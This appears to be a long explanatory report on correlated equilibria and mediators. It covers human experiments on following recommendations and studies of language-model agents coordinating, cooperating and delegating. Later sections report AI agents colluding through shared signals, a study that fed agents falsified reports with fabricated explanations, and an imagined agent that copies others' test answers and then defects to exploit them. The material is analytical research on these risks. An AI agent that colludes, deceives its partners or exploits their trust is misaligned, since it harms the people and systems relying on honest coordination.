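With entangled particles, nobody has to learn the types. Suppose each agent holds one of a pair of photons, prepared so that measurements at angles differing by *d* match with probability cos²*d*. Agent 1 measures at 0° as type 0 and at 45° as type 1. Agent 2 measures at 22.5° as type 0 and at −22.5° as type 1. Each agent plays its measurement result. The angles differ by 22.5° unless both types are 1, so the actions match with probability cos² 22.5°, or about 85 per cent. If both types are 1, the angles differ by 67.5° and the actions match only about 15 per cent of the time, so the agents again win about 85 per cent of the time, which is the highest rate quantum physics allows in this game.

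The photons link the agents' actions more closely than any shared list of random numbers could, although they carry no message between the agents. This is of little practical use to most designers, because agents who share a goal and are free to talk can tell each other their types and win every time. Entanglement helps only if the agents have to act before a message could arrive or must keep their types secret. Auletta and colleagues also cite a proof that entanglement gives no advantage in games without private information.

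### Groups that deviate together

Obedience ensures only that no agent gains by departing alone, and replacing the mediator with conversation can give groups new ways to cheat. Lepinski and colleagues found that in the earlier cheap-talk protocols for more than two agents, any two agents could choose everyone's payoffs without detection. In Bárány's protocol, for example, the agent who picks the shuffle and the agent who picks the position can agree on both in advance.

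Lepinski and colleagues designed a protocol that gives colluding agents, however many there are, no more power than they would have with an honest mediator. It relies on a physical device, such as sealed envelopes that nobody can open until all of them have been delivered. Cleve's result means that a protocol needs some physical assumption if dishonest agents may be in the majority. The secret-sharing protocol is safe without envelopes when fewer than a third of the agents might collude, for example three out of ten.

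Neither protocol helps if the plan gives a group of agents a reason to deviate from it. The 2023 paper therefore also requires *k*-resilience, which extends truthfulness and obedience to groups of up to *k* agents. The ordinary version rules out joint deviations that benefit every member of the group, while the strong version rules out any that benefit at least one member, even if others sacrifice their own payoffs to make that possible.

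These conditions can be too strict. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents who both defect would gain by switching to cooperation together, so mutual defection is not 2-resilient. But neither would keep to the deal, because each would still do better by defecting. In 1987, Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed coalition-proofness, under which a joint deviation counts only if no smaller group within it would want to deviate again. Mutual defection passes this test, but the worst device in Chicken does not. The drivers could ignore the device and toss a visible coin, which would raise their average payoffs from 3.6 to 4.5 and leave neither with a reason to break the deal.

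Coalition-proofness is enough if agents can only talk to one another. If they can sign binding side contracts, the designer needs *k*-resilience, with *k* at least as large as the biggest group that might form. On the internet, one person may be able to open any number of accounts, and then no value of *k* is large enough unless the designer can check who is behind each account.

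## Whether people follow the signal

The obedience condition gives an agent a reason to follow her recommendation only if she expects the others to follow theirs. Real people may doubt that the others will, misjudge the odds, or dislike what the signal gives them. Economists have tested whether people follow recommendations by paying participants, mostly students, to play small games in which a computer makes the recommendations and everyone knows the odds.

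### Private recommendations in Chicken

Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, used a version of Chicken in which a driver gets 48 for going alone, 39 if both yield, 9 for yielding alone and 3 in a crash. A quarter of the time, a device told both drivers to yield. Otherwise, it told one of them, picked at random, to go and the other to yield. If everyone obeyed, each would average 31.1, compared with 28.5 if a coin toss they could both see decided who went. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, put compliance in this experiment at roughly 80 per cent. The subjects earned well above the mixed-equilibrium payoff, but less than they would have earned by always obeying.

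Cason and Sharma report that subjects were reluctant to follow certain recommendations. To find out why, they replaced one of the players with a computer program that always obeyed, and subjects then followed their recommendations. They also did so when another person received the program's earnings, so envy or a sense of fairness probably doesn't explain the earlier disobedience. Cason and Sharma conclude that players disobey recommendations when playing with other people because they don't know what those people expect.

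A driver who hears "yield" and trusts the other driver to obey thinks the other will go with probability 0.6, so yielding and going both have an expected payoff of 21. This is the best device for the game, and it leaves that driver indifferent, as the best device did in the earlier example. If drivers disobey each recommendation one time in five, the probability that the other driver goes falls to 0.56. The expected payoff is then 22.8 for going and 22.2 for yielding, so a driver who expects occasional disobedience does better by ignoring "yield".

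Duffy and Feltovich ran a larger test with 192 subjects and four devices. Going alone paid 9, yielding together 7, yielding alone 3 and crashing 0. Each subject played 20 rounds with recommendations from one device and 20 without, against changing partners. Two of the devices were the equal-thirds device and a fair coin that decided who went. The third satisfied obedience but was bad for the players, because it told both to go one time in five and never told both to yield. The fourth told both to yield 80 per cent of the time. Following it would be good for both players, but it violated obedience because a driver told to yield would gain about 1.4 by going.

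| Device | Obedience holds | Average payoff if all obey | Followed "go" | Followed "yield" | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | Yes | 6.33 | 73.5% | 73.2% | 47 points |
| Fair coin | Yes | 6.00 | 56.7% | 77.7% | 34 points |
| Both go one time in five | Yes | 4.80 | 47.7% | 63.1% | 11 points |
| Both yield 80% of the time | No | 6.80 | 51.1% | 60.8% | 12 points |

The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows how much more often subjects went when told to go than when told to yield. It is a better guide than compliance alone, because people who ignore a device still sometimes do what it recommends. People who ignored the device and played this game's mixed equilibrium would match 60 per cent of "yield" recommendations and 40 per cent of "go" recommendations by chance.

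Compliance with the third device, which is valid, was 53 per cent in the last five rounds, and compliance with the invalid device ended at 51 per cent. Satisfying obedience was therefore not enough to make people follow a device that was bad for them. Duffy and Feltovich find that too many others disobeyed the third device for following it to be reliably worthwhile. At the compliance rates in the table, a driver told to go faced someone who also went about 40.5 per cent of the time, and going is worthwhile only below 40 per cent. Forges and Ray cite compliance of about 75 per cent for valid devices, but they wrongly give the third device's 53 per cent as the figure for invalid ones.

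Even the good devices raised payoffs very little. Subjects averaged 5.44 with the equal-thirds device and 5.39 with no recommendations. They still crashed in 14 per cent of rounds, compared with 16 per cent without recommendations, although the device never recommended that both go. Both members of a pair followed their recommendations only 53 per cent of the time.

### Equal incentives, unequal compliance

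Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024), in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, chose payoffs to make the comparison between devices as fair as possible. In their Chicken game, going alone pays 17, yielding together 14, yielding alone 11 and crashing 2. Half of their 96 subjects received recommendations from a public device, a fair coin, and half from a private device that picked each of the three outcomes other than a crash with equal probability. If everyone obeys, each player averages 14 under either device. Under the private device, disobeying either recommendation lowers a player's average payoff by 3 if the other player obeys.

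The subjects played 20 rounds with changing partners. The instructions explained the odds and why a player does better by following the signal if the other player follows it, and subjects had to pass a test before starting. Even so, under the private device they followed "yield" 75 per cent of the time and "go" only 65 per cent, a difference significant only at the 10 per cent level. Under the public device they followed "yield" 88 per cent of the time and "go" 69 per cent, a larger and clearer difference.

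Yielding pays 14 or 11, while going pays 17 or 2, and Bone and colleagues suggest that yielding appeals to subjects because it looks almost dominant. Some players may also have wanted the equal outcome in which both yield. But the incentives were equal only if everyone obeyed. The table shows them recalculated from the compliance rates that Bone and colleagues observed.

| Device and recommendation | Gain from obeying if all others obey | Gain at observed compliance | Compliance |
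|---|---|---|---|
| Private, "go" | 3 | 0.05 | 65% |
| Private, "yield" | 3 | 2.4 | 75% |
| Public, "go" | 3 | 1.5 | 69% |
| Public, "yield" | 9 | 5.3 | 88% |

A subject told to go risks a crash if the other player disobeys "yield". With these payoffs, going is worthwhile only if the other player yields at least 75 per cent of the time. Under the private device the other player yielded 75.4 per cent of the time, so subjects told to go had almost nothing to gain by obeying. The four compliance rates rank in the same order as the recalculated gains, but with only four cases this may be a coincidence, and each rate both affects the gains and depends on them.

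The higher rate for "yield" also doesn't show that "yield" was the more effective recommendation. In this game's mixed equilibrium, players yield 75 per cent of the time, so people who ignored the device could have produced the same figure. A treatment without a device would have settled this, but Bone and colleagues didn't run one. The devices did influence behaviour. Subjects went 41 percentage points more often when told to go than when told to yield under the private device, and 57 points more often under the public one. In Duffy and Feltovich's figures, however, the private device had more influence, so the two studies together don't show that either kind is easier to follow.

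More worrying for a designer, the subjects earned less than the mixed equilibrium would have given them. At 3 pence per point, their average pay of £7.82 with the public device and £7.50 with the private one works out at 13.0 and 12.5 points per round, compared with 13.25 in the mixed equilibrium. Every outcome except a crash gives an average of 14 points per player, so the whole shortfall came from crashes. They happened in about one round in twelve with the public device and one in eight with the private one, compared with one in sixteen in the mixed equilibrium.

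### Plain words, codes and familiar partners

A public signal worked much better in the battle of the sexes. Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016), in *Coordination via correlation*, had 214 subjects play 60 rounds of a version that pays one player 9 and the other 3 if their actions match, and nothing otherwise. In some sessions, a computer picked one of the two actions at random and announced its name to both players. In others, it announced one of two symbols with no obvious meaning, and in the rest it announced nothing. Some subjects changed partners within a group of six, while others kept the same partner throughout.

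| Announcement | Matched, changing partners | Matched, same partner |
|---|---|---|
| Name of an action | 91% | 86% |
| Symbol | 58% | 92% |
| None | 55% | 87% |

With changing partners, plain announcements raised the average payoff from 3.3 to 5.5, out of a possible 6. In the last ten rounds, subjects who heard them matched 99 per cent of the time. Symbols were hardly better than silence, although in theory they can achieve the same result as announcements. The players first had to agree on what each symbol meant. One group matched every time in the last ten rounds, while another matched only a third of the time.

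Changing partners therefore made coded messages less useful but did not clearly harm plain ones. Pairs who stayed together coordinated well whatever the announcement, and even without one, often by taking turns and ignoring the computer. Agents who already meet regularly may therefore have a workable arrangement and little need for a signal. If the agents are strangers, the message should name the action to take.

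### When the signal favours someone else

Even a fair coin toss can lead to very unequal payoffs. In *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018) tested six versions of the battle of the sexes. In each, the favoured player gets a larger payoff *M*, the other gets a smaller payoff *n*, and both get nothing if they fail to coordinate. Subjects nearly always followed recommendations that favoured them. They disobeyed unfavourable ones more often when the gap between *M* and *n* was wider or when *n*, the amount they stood to lose by disobeying, was smaller.

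Anbarcı and colleagues explain this by people's dislike of getting less than others. Suppose a player subtracts *α* points from her own payoff for every point by which the other is ahead. Obeying an unfavourable recommendation is then worth *n* − *α*(*M* − *n*), and disobeying is worth 0 if the favoured player obeys. With *M* = 13 and *n* = 7, she disobeys only if *α* is above 7/6. With *M* = 7 and *n* = 1, where the gap is the same, she disobeys if *α* is above 1/6.

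Doubt about the other player would have a similar effect. A player who cares only about her own payoff should obey an unfavourable recommendation if she thinks the other will obey with probability at least *M*/(*M* + *n*). This threshold is 65 per cent for payoffs of 13 and 7, but 87.5 per cent for 7 and 1. Favoured players nearly always obeyed, so such doubts would mostly have been mistaken, but subjects may still have had them. The distinction matters because a designer could reduce doubt by publishing compliance figures, but would need a more equal division to reduce resentment.

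In another treatment, one player in each pair could choose whether both would receive recommendations. Anbarcı and colleagues expected less demand for recommendations in the more unequal games but found no systematic difference. They also cite an experiment by Kurz and colleagues in which unequal chances of being favoured had little effect on compliance. People seem to object more to the result they are asked to accept than to unequal chances of being favoured.

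### Binding oneself in advance

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players choose whether to accept the whole device before they hear a recommendation. Forges and Ray report that Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta tested this in 2020 with games much like Moulin and Vial's three-action example. Fewer than 10 per cent of pairs accepted the device, yet about 70 per cent of subjects accepted a lottery with the same odds and prizes when it was an individual choice. If players had accepted the device independently at that rate, both players would have accepted it in about half the pairs.

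Forges and Ray suggest that players may have refused because the device gives each of them the top prize in only one of its three outcomes. But the lottery had the same drawback, so doubt about the other player seems a likelier explanation. In the three-action game, a player who commits to the device while the other refuses and plays his Nash action averages 5/3, but would get 3 from her own Nash action. When subjects didn't accept the device, 77 per cent played the Nash equilibrium.

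### Correlation without a device

People sometimes correlate their actions on their own. In a 1998 experiment by Moreno and Wooders, which Duffy and Feltovich describe, two allies won if they and a third player all chose the same side of a coin, and the third player won otherwise. They played the game once, after a period in which each player could send text messages to either or both of the others. The allies' choices were highly correlated, which independent play can't explain. The results fitted a coalition-proof correlated equilibrium.

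Players who receive no messages can coordinate only through their shared history. In 2022, Friedman and colleagues tested whether repeated play alone leads to an efficient correlated equilibrium, as theories of learning suggest it might. In Chicken, average play came close to one driver always going in some treatments, and to both cooperating in others. In a game similar to rock-paper-scissors, average play came close to a correlated equilibrium that was better for the players than the only Nash equilibrium. Duffy and Feltovich found no sign of such correlation in their rounds without recommendations, where subjects changed partners and couldn't talk.

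### Why people comply

People might follow a recommendation because doing so earns them more, because they defer to whoever issued it, or because it makes one outcome stand out. Duffy and Feltovich tested deference with their invalid device. Subjects learned to ignore its recommendations, which they would have kept following if they had simply wanted to please the experimenters. Deference may still have mattered at first, since compliance with its "yield" recommendation began at about 75 per cent and fell to just over half.

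Incentives alone can't explain the difference between plain and coded announcements, because both offer the same payoffs to players who use them in the same way. Deference is also a less likely explanation, because Duffy and colleagues never called the announcements recommendations. Naming an action probably made it a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. Forges and Ray also cite *Correlated beliefs*, in which Cason, Sharma and Vadovič (2020) asked subjects to predict how others would play and found beliefs consistent with play correlated around focal points.

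A cleaner experiment would vary one of these causes at a time. To test incentives, subjects could play Bone and colleagues' game against programs known to obey "yield" either 65 or 85 per cent of the time. Obeying "go" is the better choice only when the rate is 85 per cent, so subjects who respond to incentives should obey it only then. Deference and focal points predict the same behaviour at both rates. To separate deference from focal points, the same plain message could come from the experimenter in some sessions and from a coin the subjects toss themselves in others. Some sessions should have no signal, to show how often subjects would have chosen each action anyway.

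### What a designer should measure

Overall compliance is a poor test of a device. A trial should record what people do after each recommendation and what similar people do without a signal. The designer can then use the observed rates in the obedience inequalities instead of assuming perfect obedience. In the report's original Chicken game, for instance, a driver told to go by the equal-thirds device gains by obeying only if at least two thirds of the drivers told to yield do so. At 73 per cent compliance the gain is about 0.2, compared with 1 under perfect obedience.

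The trial should also count crashes and payoffs, since a device can strongly influence behaviour without leaving people better off. It must run long enough for people to learn, because Duffy and Feltovich's invalid device would have looked acceptable in the first few rounds. The subjects in these experiments played for small sums, and most of them met strangers. Firms or governments with more at stake may follow the signal more or less often, and a designer can find out only by testing the device on agents like those who will use it, with payoffs in similar proportions.

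## Shared signals among AI systems

The experiments with students provide little evidence about how computer programs would respond to a signal. Many programs that act for people now run on large language models. One model can run as thousands of identical copies, which may coordinate in ways that human strangers cannot. A designer should first find out how well these agents do without a signal, because the signal has to improve on that result.

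### Copies of a model playing without a signal

A copy of a model might predict what another copy will do from what it would do itself. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in about 53,000 games with 13 models. Two were commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the other 11 were smaller models that anyone can download. Each copy was told the payoffs and that the others ran the same model. It then gave its probability of taking each action, without exchanging messages or seeing earlier rounds.

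Scores for each game run from −1, for the lowest total payoff in the table, to 1, for the highest. A score of 0 means the agents did as well as in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium (one in which all players use the same strategy). Gemini averaged 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged between 0.86 and 1.00 in four kinds, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, the battle of the sexes and a game about paying for public goods. The smaller models did well in some games where both players should do the same thing. Several of these models scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions, because both copies of the model tended to make the same choice.

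In most of these games, independent players can score above 0, although Sinishaw and colleagues take such a score as a sign of coordination that independent players would not achieve. In a stag hunt, the worst symmetric equilibrium is for both to hunt hares, so two agents who each decide separately to hunt the stag score 1. In Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, two drivers who always yield would also score 1 without any correlation between their actions. Sinishaw and colleagues also calculated the payoffs from the two stated strategies, as if each agent then drew its action separately.

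Games in which the players must differ are more informative. Suppose two agents get 1 each for choosing different actions and nothing otherwise. If each independently chooses the first action with probability *p*, they differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. The mixed equilibrium, which scores 0, already achieves that, so two copies can score above 0 only if they use different strategies. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in these games.

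It isn't clear how the copies chose different actions. The experimenters queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, which would be enough if both copies reasoned that Player 1 should take the first action. But Sinishaw and colleagues write that the agents had no player number to break the tie. If the copies did use such a label, it worked as a shared signal that a designer could supply with almost no effort.

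Larger groups did much worse. In games between two teams, with four to six agents in total, the best of the smaller models scored up to 0.59 when each agent had two actions. With three actions, nearly all the scores were negative. The two commercial models didn't play these games because of the cost, so stronger models might do better. Still, a signal would probably help a group more than it would help two copies that can guess each other's choice.

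### Relaxing the obedience condition

Real agents rarely satisfy every obedience inequality exactly. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, therefore let each agent gain something by disobeying, up to a limit called the slack. For every action *a* and every alternative *b*, their condition is

Σ *p*(*a*, *s*) × [*u*(*b*, *s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*)] ≤ *γ*(*a*),

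where the sum runs over the others' actions *s*. The left side is what the agent would gain by replacing *a* with *b*, weighted by how often *a* occurs. Setting the slack *γ*(*a*) to 0 gives back ordinary obedience. Many distributions usually satisfy the relaxed condition, so the model predicts the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that spreads probability most evenly over the combinations of actions. There is always exactly one such distribution.

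The table shows this calculation for Chicken, with the same slack on "go" for both drivers. "Yield" needs no slack in these cases.

| Slack on "go" | Both yield | Only row goes | Only column goes | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.8% | 29.7% | 29.7% | 14.8% |
| 0.1 | 25.7% | 27.7% | 27.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.25 or more | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Zhao and colleagues chose the slacks that best fitted observed play, then compared the result with an older model called logit quantal response equilibrium. In the older model, agents choose independently and take better actions more often, with one parameter for how strongly payoffs influence them. The comparison used twelve two-player, two-action games that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura had earlier tested on people. Zhao and colleagues added 201,600 decisions by six OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and a "mini" version of each. (Their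 main text describes all six as GPT-5.x models, but the appendix gives this list.)

In the next table, misfit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when a prediction matches the observed frequencies exactly.

| Players | Cases | Misfit with relaxed obedience | Misfit with independent play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People with people** | 12 | 0.0040 | 0.0093 |
| **AI with AI** | 432 | 0.2353 | 0.2425 |
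| **People with AI** | 144 | 0.1001 | 0.0890 |

The new model fits better in the first two groups and worse in the third. For the third group, Zhao and colleagues multiplied the frequencies with which people and models had chosen each action, rather than having people play against AIs, so the two players' choices are independent by construction.

Much of the better fit comes from extra parameters. The new model has four slacks in these games and the older model has one parameter, although three numbers are enough to describe how often each of the four combinations occurs. When all the slacks are set equal, so that both models have one parameter, the misfit for people rises to 0.0072. That is about 40 per cent of the full improvement. This restricted version fits better than the older model in six of the twelve games and worse in five, with one tie. Zhao and colleagues measured the fit on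 the same data they used to choose the parameters, which favours the more flexible model. For AI agents, three extra parameters reduced the misfit by only 3 per cent.

The better fit doesn't show that the AI agents' choices were correlated either. Each decision came from a separate request, with no history, no public signal and nothing to identify the other AI model. Some pairs were assembled afterwards from separately collected decisions. If such decisions are independent, multiplying the two AI models' observed frequencies would predict their joint play with an average misfit of about 0.0025, the sampling error expected from 200 pairs. Both models in the table have misfits roughly a hundred times larger. Zhao and colleagues don't report this comparison, which would be a more direct test for correlation.

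The tests also covered seven games with three to seven actions per player. The new model fitted better for 111 of 147 pairs of AI models and worse for 24, with 12 unclear. Nearly all of its average advantage came from two games in which the older model gave almost no probability to combinations of actions that the agents chose. The new model did worst when agents were most predictable. In one game, pairs of GPT-5 models chose the same equilibrium 98 or 99 per cent of the time, while the entropy rule kept some probability on other outcomes. In a three-player game, the new model fitted better for all 56 groups of AI models and reduced misfit by 22 per cent on average, but it had nine slacks.

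The relaxed inequalities are probably more useful to a designer for diagnosing agents' behavior than for predicting it. After a trial, the slack needed for each action shows where agents give up the most by not choosing a different action.

### A coordinator for a team of programs

The simplest case for a signal is a team with one owner and one goal, such as robots in a warehouse. Engineers often train such teams by reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error. The programs usually share information during training but act on their own afterwards. Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is the wrong default when the owner already monitors the whole team, because training can't make a robot respond to a change it can't see. They propose a coordinator that watches the whole system and occasionally sends each agent a role or a goal,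 leaving the details to the agents.

Their example has as many lanes as agents. An agent alone in its lane earns 1, and agents who share a lane each lose *c*. If four identical agents choose lanes at random, each has a lane to itself with probability (3/4)³, or about 0.42. When *c* is 1, each agent's average payoff is 0.42 − 0.58 = −0.16. As the team grows, each agent's probability of a collision approaches 63 per cent. A coordinator that gives each agent a different lane raises everyone's payoff to 1.

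Lee and colleagues acknowledge that fixed roles would solve this problem just as well. They therefore consider a 200-step run in which four agents' correct lanes change every 25 steps and only the coordinator can see the change. If it sends new instructions every ten steps, a change at step 25 leaves the team on the old assignment until step 30. If it sends them less often than every 25 steps, it misses some changes altogether. However, relying on the coordinator makes the team vulnerable if it fails. In one setting the team earned 670 with the coordinator and 432 without it. Teams that received instructions less often lost a smaller share of their earnings when the coordinator failed.

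These results come from a small illustrative game and don't test whether agents obey instructions. The agents share one reward, so none has a reason to ignore an instruction. Even selfish agents would follow the lane assignments, because every other lane is taken, so changing lanes would cause a collision. The coordinator could therefore make the whole list of assignments public.

Teams with an opponent need to keep their signal secret, just as the two allies in the earlier matching game had to hide their coin from the third player. In 2021, Federico Cacciamani and colleagues trained neural networks to use such a signal. Team members couldn't communicate during play, but their networks all received a random signal whose probabilities were also learned in training. The teams reached coordinated equilibria in test games where earlier reinforcement-learning methods had not. The same correlation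 can also help agents collude. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats collusion as one of three main ways that groups of AI agents can fail.

It is harder to say whether AI agents with separate interests would obey private recommendations. Sampat's networks learned to ignore their recommendations until the training rewarded obedience. None of the studies of language models here measures how often the models obey recommendations from a device like equal thirds in Chicken. Such a test would be inexpensive, and it should include rounds without recommendations, as a trial with people should. It should also include both pairs of different models and pairs of copies of the same model.

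### Similarity scores in a prisoner's dilemma

No recommendation can support cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because an agent gains by defecting whatever the other does. This argument assumes that the other agent's action stays the same when the first agent changes its own. That assumption looks odd for two copies of one program, because if they always decide alike, whenever one cooperates the other does too.

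Philosophers disagree about whether this should affect the agent's choice. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. According to causal decision theory, it should consider only what its choice causes, so it should defect even against an exact copy.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium between these views. Suppose that two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let *b* be the probability that, if one agent changes its action, the other makes the same change. An agent that switches from mutual cooperation to defecting expects *b* + 3(1 − *b*) = 3 − 2*b*, which is less than 2 if *b* is above 1/2. An agent that switches from mutual defection to cooperating expects 2*b*, which is more than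 1 under the same condition. So if *b* is above 1/2, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium of this kind. If *b* is 0, the definition is the same as Nash equilibrium.

Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar they were to the other player, using scores from 0 to 100 per cent, and sampled each decision ten times. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, six models went from never cooperating at 0 per cent to always cooperating at 100 per cent. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. Three of the six, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B, switched abruptly.

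Among the remaining models, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 per cent, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Similarity also helped much less in a game with more than two players.

The scores change how some models evaluate a deviation. They don't work like a correlation device, because they neither recommend an action nor help an agent predict a random event. A model that reasons causally has no reason to respond to them, and in its written reasoning GPT 5.4 mini often treated the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't affect.

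A score should matter only if it predicts how the other agent will act in the game. Most of the models didn't check this. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from a particular test, such as one on moral dilemmas, scientific knowledge or everyday interests, and the choice of test made little difference. They also tried scores based on random coin tosses or die rolls, which only DeepSeek and Gemma identified as meaningless. Even so, when such a score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek cooperated about a quarter of the time and Gemma about two thirds.

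The source of the similarity score mattered much more when Kundu and colleagues measured similarity than when they made up the number. They gave the five models real tests and scored similarity by how often their answers agreed. With scores from a difficult test of expert knowledge, on which the models often disagreed, the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma was 1.02, hardly better than mutual defection. With scores from moral questions, it was 1.73. When the models instead judged one another's similarity by reading explanations of answers to a personality test, the average payoff was 1.80, which achieves 80 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation.

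These gains are large for such a simple signal, but the signal is easy to abuse. GPT 5.4 mini defects at every score, so a partner that cooperates because their score is high gets a payoff of 0. Someone could exploit other agents by building one that answers the test questions as they do and then defects. A designer should therefore base the score on past behaviour in similar games, and check that it predicts what agents do when they would gain by defecting.

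### Mediators that act for the agents

A mediator can also support cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma if agents can let it act for them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mediator whose plan is public and depends on who has delegated to it. Suppose it cooperates for both agents if both delegate, but defects for an agent that delegates alone. With the payoffs above, if the other agent delegates, an agent gets 2 by delegating too and only 1 by refusing and defecting. If the other agent refuses, delegating gives the same payoff as defecting. An agent therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting.

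Agents can't achieve cooperation here by committing in advance to an ordinary device, because those who accept it follow the plan even when another agent refuses. This mediator changes the action it takes for an agent if the other doesn't delegate, so neither can exploit a cooperator by refusing. Mutual defection without the mediator is still an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by being the only one to delegate.

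Tewolde and colleagues tested this arrangement and several others on six language models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. The models played a prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which everyone gains from cooperation but individuals have reasons not to cooperate. Each agent proposed a mediator, and the agents then voted on which one to use. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which more successful models became more common.

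| Arrangement | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **New partners, with longer histories** | 0.23 | Not tested |
| **New partners, with recent histories** | 0.32 | Not tested |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract with payments** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The longer histories also covered what an agent's past partners had experienced with others. This information didn't help, which is another reason to keep a signal simple. Each combination of models, game and arrangement was run only three times, so the difference between a mediator and repeated play is within the margin of error. But both did far better than no arrangement, and selection made them more effective.

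The average for mediators also combines very different results across models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash earned about 0.86, compared with 0.24 for GPT-4o. In some cases, GPT-4o identified delegating as the best choice but still picked at random to "stay unpredictable". Designers therefore can't assume that an agent will choose the action it has identified as best.

A mediator that acts for agents needs more power than one that only advises them. It has to know which agents have delegated to it, and they must be unable to take back control once the others have committed. This arrangement may suit trading programs on a single platform, which can carry out their actions. It would be much harder to set up between agents whose owners can override them.

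### When public reports are false

Agents that rely on public information can be misled by errors in it. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, studied this in repeated stag hunts between copies of the same language model, using seven models and groups of up to five agents. In the main setting, an agent that chooses the stag gets 4 if at least three of the five agents choose it, and 0 otherwise. An agent that hunts hares always gets 2. If an agent thinks that each of the other four chooses the stag independently and with the same probability, the stag offers it a higher expected payoff only when that probability is above about 39 per cent.

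The agents chose one after another, and each could read the choices already announced. The researchers secretly reversed some agents' choices before the next agent saw them, then prompted the same model again to write a false explanation for each reversed choice. The other agents didn't know this could happen.

| Agents with reversed choices | Success on original choices | Success after reversal |
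|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 97% |
| 80% | 78% | 12% |

Most of the fall from 97 to 12 per cent follows arithmetically from the experiment's design, which changed the agents' actual moves as well as what the others saw. If all five agents choose the stag and the researchers reverse four of those choices, only one agent is left hunting it, so the hunt fails even if none of them has lost confidence. The agents' own choices changed much less.

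The false reports probably affected those choices somewhat. An agent that had seen only stag choices was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose the stag than one that had seen none. When most reports were false, agents' choices also followed the public record more closely than they followed the hidden original choices. But these are only associations, and the five-agent games had no rounds without false reports for comparison. The agents also had instructions to help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium, so selfish agents might respond more strongly to false reports. To isolate the effect of misinformation, an experiment would have to falsify the reports without changing the actions.

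When 80 per cent of the agents were corrupted, the honest ones earned an average of 1.44, less than the 2 they could have earned by hunting hares. A designer should therefore give agents a way to recognize when a public record is unreliable and a safe action to take if it is.

### Different priors and unfamiliar partners

Copies of one model learn from the same data, so they may start with similar beliefs. Agents from different developers may not, in which case a signal designed for a common prior can fail. For example, suppose AI agents decide for the two firms in the investment game, *e* is 0.1, and the public signal is "invest" in every good market and in 60 per cent of bad ones. The first agent thinks good and bad markets are equally likely, as the designer does. The second thinks the probability of a good market is only 0.4.

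When the first agent hears "invest", it believes the market is good with probability 0.625. If the second agent also invests, the first expects to gain 0.625 × 0.6 − 0.375 × 0.9 ≈ 0.04, so it would follow the signal. The second agent believes the market is good with probability 0.53 and expects to lose about 0.11 by investing, so it would not follow the signal. If the first agent knows this, it expects to invest alone, which gives 0.625 × 0.5 − 0.375 × 1 ≈ −0.06. It therefore ignores the signal too, even though it agrees with the designer about everything.

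To get both agents to invest, the designer would have to say "invest" in at most 44 per cent of bad markets. This works only if she knows the more pessimistic agent's prior and the first agent knows that the signal now suits the second. Signals that depend less on beliefs about the world, such as a coin toss, are easier to share.

Some evidence suggests that models from different developers draw different conclusions from the same material. When Kundu and colleagues asked models to judge how similar another model was to them, the scores depended more on the judge than on the model or test being judged. Two agents that computed their own scores could therefore disagree about whether they were similar enough to cooperate. The designer can avoid this by publishing one score for both, but the models also responded differently to the same score.

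Conventions can cause a similar problem even if agents agree about all the facts. Suppose two agents each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same one, each gets a payoff of 1 for any of the first nine levers or 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Agents trained together can settle on any of the first nine and always get 1. But if two agents are trained separately and each settles on one of those nine at random, they match one time in nine and average about 0.11. They would do much better with the tenth lever, because it is the only one that each can pick out without knowing the other's habits.

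Hengyuan Hu and colleagues developed a training method called other-play in 2020. Sinishaw and colleagues describe it as addressing the question of what coordination is still possible when agents can't count on sharing conventions or labels. Their own experiment doesn't answer that question, because each agent knew that its partner was a copy of itself. Tewolde and colleagues paired different models, and their agents cooperated much less when partners changed every round, even when they had records of past behaviour.

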